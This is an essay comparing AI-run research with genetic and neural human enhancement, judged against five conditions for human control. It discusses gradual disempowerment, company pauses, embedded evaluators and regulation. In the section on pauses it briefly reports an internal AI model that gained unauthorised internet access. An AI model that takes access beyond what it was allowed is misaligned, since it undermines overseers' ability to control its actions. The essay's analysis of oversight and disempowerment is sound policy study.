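Raising IQ would speed up intellectual progress only if people with more ability discover more. The longest-running evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. Its researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance exam meant for 17-year-olds and have followed the high scorers ever since. In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people who had scored in the top 1% in mathematics about forty years earlier. Between them, they had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. These figures are all far above what one would expect of ordinary people.

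Differences in ability within the top 1% also mattered. In 2010, Kimberley Robertson and colleagues divided a larger group from the study into quarters. Compared with the bottom quarter, the top quarter had about five times the odds of having published in science or technology and about three times the odds of holding a patent. This matters for HIA because it contradicts the common belief that extra ability stops helping above an IQ of about 120.

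The study cannot show that ability caused the success. A child with an outstanding score at 13 may get better teaching, more encouragement and a place at a better university. Her parents may also have had more money. And some of the outcomes are competitive, so raising everyone's ability would not create more tenured posts.

*The Social Origins of Inventors* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2017) linked the test scores of Finnish military conscripts to patent records and compared brothers of similar age, who had the same parents and much the same upbringing. The brother with the higher score was still more likely to become an inventor. This makes it much more likely that ability itself helps people invent, although brothers can differ in other ways that help with both tests and inventions.

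Early tests also miss many of the people who later do the best work. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman chose about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. None of them won a Nobel prize, but two boys whose scores had been too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. Arne Güllich and colleagues reviewed research on world-class performers in science, music, chess and sport in 2025 and found that about 90% of the top adults had not been among the top performers when young. Ability can still be important, since most of the late developers were probably well above average as children, but much else decides who makes major discoveries.

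None of these studies can show what a person seven standard deviations above average would achieve. The most able group in Stanley's study had ability found in about one in 10,000 people, which is less than four standard deviations above average. Any estimate of how much more people above that level would discover is an extrapolation, whether the estimate is enormous or zero.

For smaller gains, the idea production function gives a rough upper limit. Suppose people with IQs above 145 did all research, and a 5-point rise in everyone's IQ made them 2.8 times as numerous. With λ at 0.75, research would run about 2.2 times as fast at first if all the extra people became researchers, then slow again as the easier ideas ran out. The true gain would be much smaller, because people below 145 do a lot of research and many people above it do none.

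Many people with the ability to do research never get to use it. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé followed the careers of International Mathematical Olympiad contestants. Those with higher scores went on to publish more mathematics. But among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers than those from high-income countries and received less than half as many citations. Scholarships for these students would add able researchers within a few years, without any advances in biology.

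## What people would need to keep control of either route

Scholarships for gifted students would leave research about as easy to govern as it is today. AI-run research and strong enhancement might not, because either could give a few people, or a few machines, far more ability than everyone else has. People have meaningful control of such a process if they understand enough to judge it, set its aims, and can refuse, stop or reverse it. In practice they also need time to use those powers, and protection from a small group that would use them on everyone's behalf. That makes five conditions:

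- Understanding: people know enough about the process to judge it.
- Aims: the people it affects decide what it is for.
- Refusal: they can turn it down, stop it or undo it.
- Time: they can decide before it is too late to matter.
- Spread of power: no small group can decide alone.

A well-run drug trial meets most of these conditions. A committee independent of the drug company has to approve the trial before it starts. Doctors explain the drug in plain words, and volunteers can take the consent form home to think about it. They can also leave the trial whenever they like, though leaving does not undo a side effect.

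### How much people need to understand

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the philosopher Ratti divides control over scientific work into tracking and tracing. He adapts them from an account of autonomous weapons, according to which keeping a person "in the loop" achieves little if that person cannot influence or understand the machine.

Tracking requires a method to respond to standards the field accepts, and scientists to be able to establish that it does. Tracing requires that at least one scientist can follow how the method reached its result. Ratti's example is PCR, a standard technique for copying DNA. Biologists check each step against current benchmarks, which is tracking, and can explain how the steps led to the final result, which is tracing. A method can meet either requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Scientists are more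 likely to notice that a method is bad if it is easy to trace.

The Riemann proof scores high on tracking and low on tracing. Mathematicians could establish that it met their standard of validity, but nobody can follow its 17 million lines. A system can also have the opposite problem, producing results that look good while failing at tracking. Ratti describes a neural network that classifies medical images as cancerous by using non-medical information left in them by mistake. Its answers may be right for a reason no doctor would accept, and they could be wrong at a hospital whose images lack that information.

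Paul Humphreys, another philosopher, argued that machine learning could push people out of the centre of science, because a deep network builds internal representations that nobody can fully translate into human terms. Psychiatrists, for example, can help choose the features a model uses, such as the thickness of the cortex, and explain why each one matters. Features that the network constructs itself may have no such explanation. Ratti considers Humphreys too pessimistic, since scientists still control other important parts of these systems.

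But he adds that machine learning can also commit scientists to subtle choices of method that affect the aims of their research. Scientists can lose authority over those aims in this way without anyone taking it from them. If AI makes some questions easy to answer, researchers will tend to ask those, and a field could end up with priorities that nobody chose.

Ratti's version of tracking covers only scientific standards, so a drug project could meet all of them and still pursue something patients would reject. The account of weapons he started from is more demanding because it requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. Heidari and Mohseni's two-part test for delegating research likewise protects both the researchers' understanding and the authority of the people affected.

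### The missile crisis in 31 hours

People who understand a process and have the right to stop it can still act too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The crisis lasted 13 days. If history had run ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, less than an hour to persuade his captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if those involved had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and far riskier course.

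MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but human thought and institutions do not. If everything sped up tenfold, the outcome would be the same, because people would also think ten times as fast. They compare asymmetric acceleration to living through the past century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Voters would see forty years' worth of technological change in the four years between elections. AI advisers could help a president, but she would still have to read the advice and decide whether to trust it.

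MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave some of the resulting problems to later, better AI. The exceptions are problems that arise before anyone has an aligned superintelligent system, and problems whose solutions work only if people start early, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power. The steps they want now include spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, keeping the best AI available to many parties, and designing laws on the rights of digital beings and on property in space.

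An agreement to share power has to come early partly because a small lead can grow. Suppose a country's output is proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of months until growth would, in theory, become infinite. One country is always three months ahead of its rival:

| Months left for the rival | Months left for the leader | Leader's output relative to rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 21 | 1.14 times |
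| 6 | 3 | 2 times |
| 4 | 1 | 4 times |

In twenty months, two nearly equal countries have become a strong one and a weak one, although the delay between them never changed. No real economy would follow this curve to the end, but any growth that keeps speeding up has the same effect. The stronger country would have little reason to sign an agreement it might have welcomed when it was unsure of winning.

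### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI improves gradually and no AI system tries to seize power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people fairly well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and because institutions depend on their work. Firms need staff, who could strike or leave, and governments need taxpayers.

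If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer need people to do it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, which can then use their wealth to influence politics. People may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement happen sooner.

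People could lose influence over the economy even as they get richer. Workers now earn about 60% of national income in the United States. If the economy grew tenfold while that share fell to 12%, workers together would earn twice as much as before, but their earnings could direct only a fifth as large a share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

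If a research project needs scientists, its leaders have to listen when enough of those scientists object. A company whose AI systems could do the work alone could carry on despite the objections, so scientists would lose a power of refusal that no law gives them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment*, challenging an assumption it finds in several such scenarios, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The objection has some merit, because AI companies need chip factories, power grids, working courts and paying customers. Mass unemployment or a political crisis could cut off investment in AI long before people had lost most of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the economy might look healthy throughout by the usual measures, so the crisis that would interrupt progress might never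 come.

Norway is another somewhat reassuring example. The state earns a great deal from oil and gas, which employ few people, yet the country is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's advice to strengthen institutions early. However, most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

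### Two pauses and a waiting period

Two leading AI companies slowed their own work in 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got unauthorised internet access. Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building one, from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and security first.

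Both decisions show that a company can refuse to continue, and both bought some time. They were voluntary, and each company decides when to resume. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's delay is partial, since smaller-scale research continues. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, but nobody has set one up. Scientific American reports that it would need the leading laboratories to take part.

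Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. If each model has to help build the next, a wait of w days allows at most 365/w generations a year:

| Wait between generations | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

The 14-day wait has little effect while progress is slow. It would lengthen a six-month generation by about 8%, but if AI cut each generation to two weeks, the wait would halve the pace. It therefore slows progress most when people are most likely to fall behind. But it covers only the newest model, so people and older models can keep working in the meantime, and two weeks is not long to study a system nobody has seen before. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new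 AI model* attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time less than two weeks earlier.

### Outside evaluators

Outsiders can judge AI-run research only if they can see it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. It proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

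The nonprofit METR provided Anthropic's first embedded evaluators in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

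METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. According to UNN's summary, models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. METR stresses that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

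A few evaluators outside Anthropic can now trace some of its work, in Ratti's sense. Anthropic chose them, and everyone else has to trust them. Their access still clearly improves understanding, especially as Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The evaluators inspect and report, but Anthropic decides whether to train the next model.

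### Who can stop a company

Amodei now wants governments to have that power, though he still opposes stopping AI altogether, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period between models. Regulators could also block the training or release of models above certain thresholds if the safeguards were too weak (La Nación, *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). The law would help meet all the conditions except authority over aims, which it would leave mostly to the companies.

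OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the companies would agree on thresholds and measure them partly by perplexity, a standard test of how well a model predicts text:

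perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i).

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N words before seeing it. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores also do not measure whether people can still supervise a model, which is what OpenAI wants the first threshold to reflect.

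OpenAI would raise the limit as safety methods improve and as human capabilities grow, so successful enhancement would become a reason to allow more capable AI. If human capabilities are measured in people who use AI tools, better AI would also raise the limit that is supposed to contain it.

The proposal leaves power with the companies because it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already asked in September whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

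Existing laws do less than Amodei proposes. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to use any. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires makers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies and make them withdraw a model from the European market. But withdrawal would not by itself keep a company from using the model for research in its own laboratory.

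Some people want AI systems to take over more of these decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) covered a public dispute about this among AI leaders in late November. Lotz said she had reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Yet in February he had told The New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn control over to AI. People can delegate a task to a better decision-maker and keep meaningful control if they can take the task back, but the right to take it back is of little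 use if nobody has kept the skills to do the task.

### Children who cannot consent

The person most affected by genetic enhancement cannot refuse it, because she does not exist when her parents decide. If they select her embryo from several, it is hard to argue that the choice made her worse off, since she would never have been born if they had selected another. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Editing, however, changes an embryo that might have developed anyway, so a mistake could leave the same child worse off than she would have been.

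A heritable gene edit can outlast the person who first carries it. Suppose scientists edit both of a person's copies of a gene, and she and all her descendants have two children each with partners who lack the edit. Both of her children inherit one edited copy, and each passes it on to each of their own children with a probability of one half. On average, two people in every later generation will carry the edit. If doctors found a fault fifty years later, they could treat the carriers they could find, but they could not withdraw the edit. Embryo selection doesn't have this problem, since it uses only variants the parents already carry.

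In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a person whose parents designed her might be unable to see herself as the author of her own life. Advocates reply that no child consents to her genes or her schooling either. In 2001, Julian Savulescu went further and argued that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. Benson-Tilsen defends what he calls genomic liberty, a broad freedom for parents to choose their children's genomes.

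The comparison with schooling is partly fair, and a general gain in ability would probably give a child more choices. But a child can argue with a teacher, and parents can change schools when something goes wrong. The argument is weakest for changes that serve the parents more than the child. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine technology that lets religious parents alter their children's beliefs. A child who grew up unable to doubt those beliefs would be unable to object to what her parents had done.

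### Rules on editing and choosing embryos

Most countries with a policy on heritable editing forbid it. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. None expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable editing, so the ban lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. In May 2025, three international organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

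These rules can deter people but cannot undo edits already made. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who still have the edits. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

Britain's rules on mitochondrial donation are one example of a middle course. Since 2015 the law has let clinics replace faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, with healthy ones from a donor's egg, but the fertility regulator must approve each case. Girls born this way can pass the change on. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025. A similar system for gene editing would let people study a few children before allowing more, though they would have to wait a generation to learn about adult intelligence.

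The rules on embryo selection vary much more. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, which rules out selecting for intelligence. Germany also limits testing to serious hereditary disease and a high risk of stillbirth or miscarriage. The United States has no federal law on which traits parents may choose.

Leaving the choice to parents spreads power. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" in 1974 and thought its great virtue was that no central authority would decide what future people would be like. Twentieth-century eugenics programmes, in which governments forcibly sterilised people, are a strong argument for keeping the state out of such choices. But a market can concentrate decisions too. If most parents relied on a few companies' polygenic scores, those companies would largely determine what counted as a better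 embryo. Herasight keeps its scoring method secret, so parents who use it cannot fully judge what they are selecting for.

### Implants that depend on a company

An adult can agree to a brain implant and have it switched off, which makes refusal much easier. But she may need the manufacturer for as long as she keeps the implant. More than 350 blind people had received retinal implants from the American company Second Sight when it ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting the devices, leaving some people with implants nobody would repair. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. She had come to feel that it was part of her and wanted to keep it, but she lost it after its maker ran out of money.

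An enhancement implant could leave its user dependent on its manufacturer even if the company did well. Someone whose job depended on the device could hardly refuse a price rise or new terms. Contracts could require spare parts, published repair instructions and money set aside for support, but regulators approve implants mainly on whether they are safe and effective.

Companies may also learn a lot from the signals they record. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation examined 30 companies that sell headsets and other brain-sensing products to consumers, and found that 29 appeared to have no meaningful limits on their access to users' neural data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. UNESCO's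 member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025.

The two routes share some owners. Elon Musk runs both Neuralink and the AI company xAI. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to found. If people came to rely on an implant to keep up with AI, the same company might supply both the implant and the AI.

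### An enhanced minority

Unequal access matters more as enhancement gets stronger. Suppose 1% of a generation receives a gain and everyone else stays the same. If IQ is normally distributed, a gain of 5 points would make that 1% about 3% of the people with IQs above 145. A gain of 50 points, which Benson-Tilsen calculates for a very large change in polygenic scores, would make them more than 80%. If universities, courts and laboratories kept recruiting the most able people, an enhanced minority could come to run them without breaking any rules.

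Advocates expect costs to fall, as they did for reading a genome, which cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. Herasight has charged up to $50,000 for embryo selection, and that price could fall substantially. IVF is harder to make cheap because it needs doctors, drugs and surgery, and a single round in the United States usually costs more than $15,000. Governments could pay for it, as Israel already does for most women until they have two children.

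Falling prices would still not help everyone, because a person born before a genetic method became affordable could never have it. The first enhanced children would therefore live alongside a whole generation of unenhanced contemporaries, even if every later child had access. Drugs and implants would not create this divide, as long as adults could get them later.

Under the halt-then-enhance plan, an institution that picked a few kind people to enhance would be deciding who becomes powerful. Open access would avoid that choice but give up the screening for kindness. Either way, the rest of society would need some of the protections it wants from AI companies, such as outside evaluators and a way to say no.

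### The conditions side by side

The greatest weakness of AI-run research is that people may have too little time to react. Companies can stop their machines, and evaluators have begun to inspect the laboratories, but a system that speeds up its own development could move too fast for people to use their rights. Genetic enhancement gives societies decades to react, but its greatest weakness is that the child cannot refuse it.

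| Condition | AI-run research | Human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Checkers can verify some results that nobody can trace; a few outside evaluators see inside companies | Drugs and implants can go through trials; nobody would know the full effect of many edits until a child grew up |
| Aims | Companies mostly choose, and fields may drift towards what AI does well | Parents or users choose, partly from what companies offer |
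| Refusal | Companies can pause; European regulators can withdraw a model from sale; published discoveries are hard to take back | Weakest for genetic methods: the child cannot refuse, and edits pass to descendants. Adults can refuse implants but may come to depend on them |
| Time | Weakest: research may outrun elections, courts and review; waiting periods are short and voluntary | Plenty for genetic methods, which take a generation; less for drugs and implants |
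| Spread of power | A few companies own the leading systems and choose their evaluators | Wide if access is cheap and public; poor if an early minority gains a large advantage |
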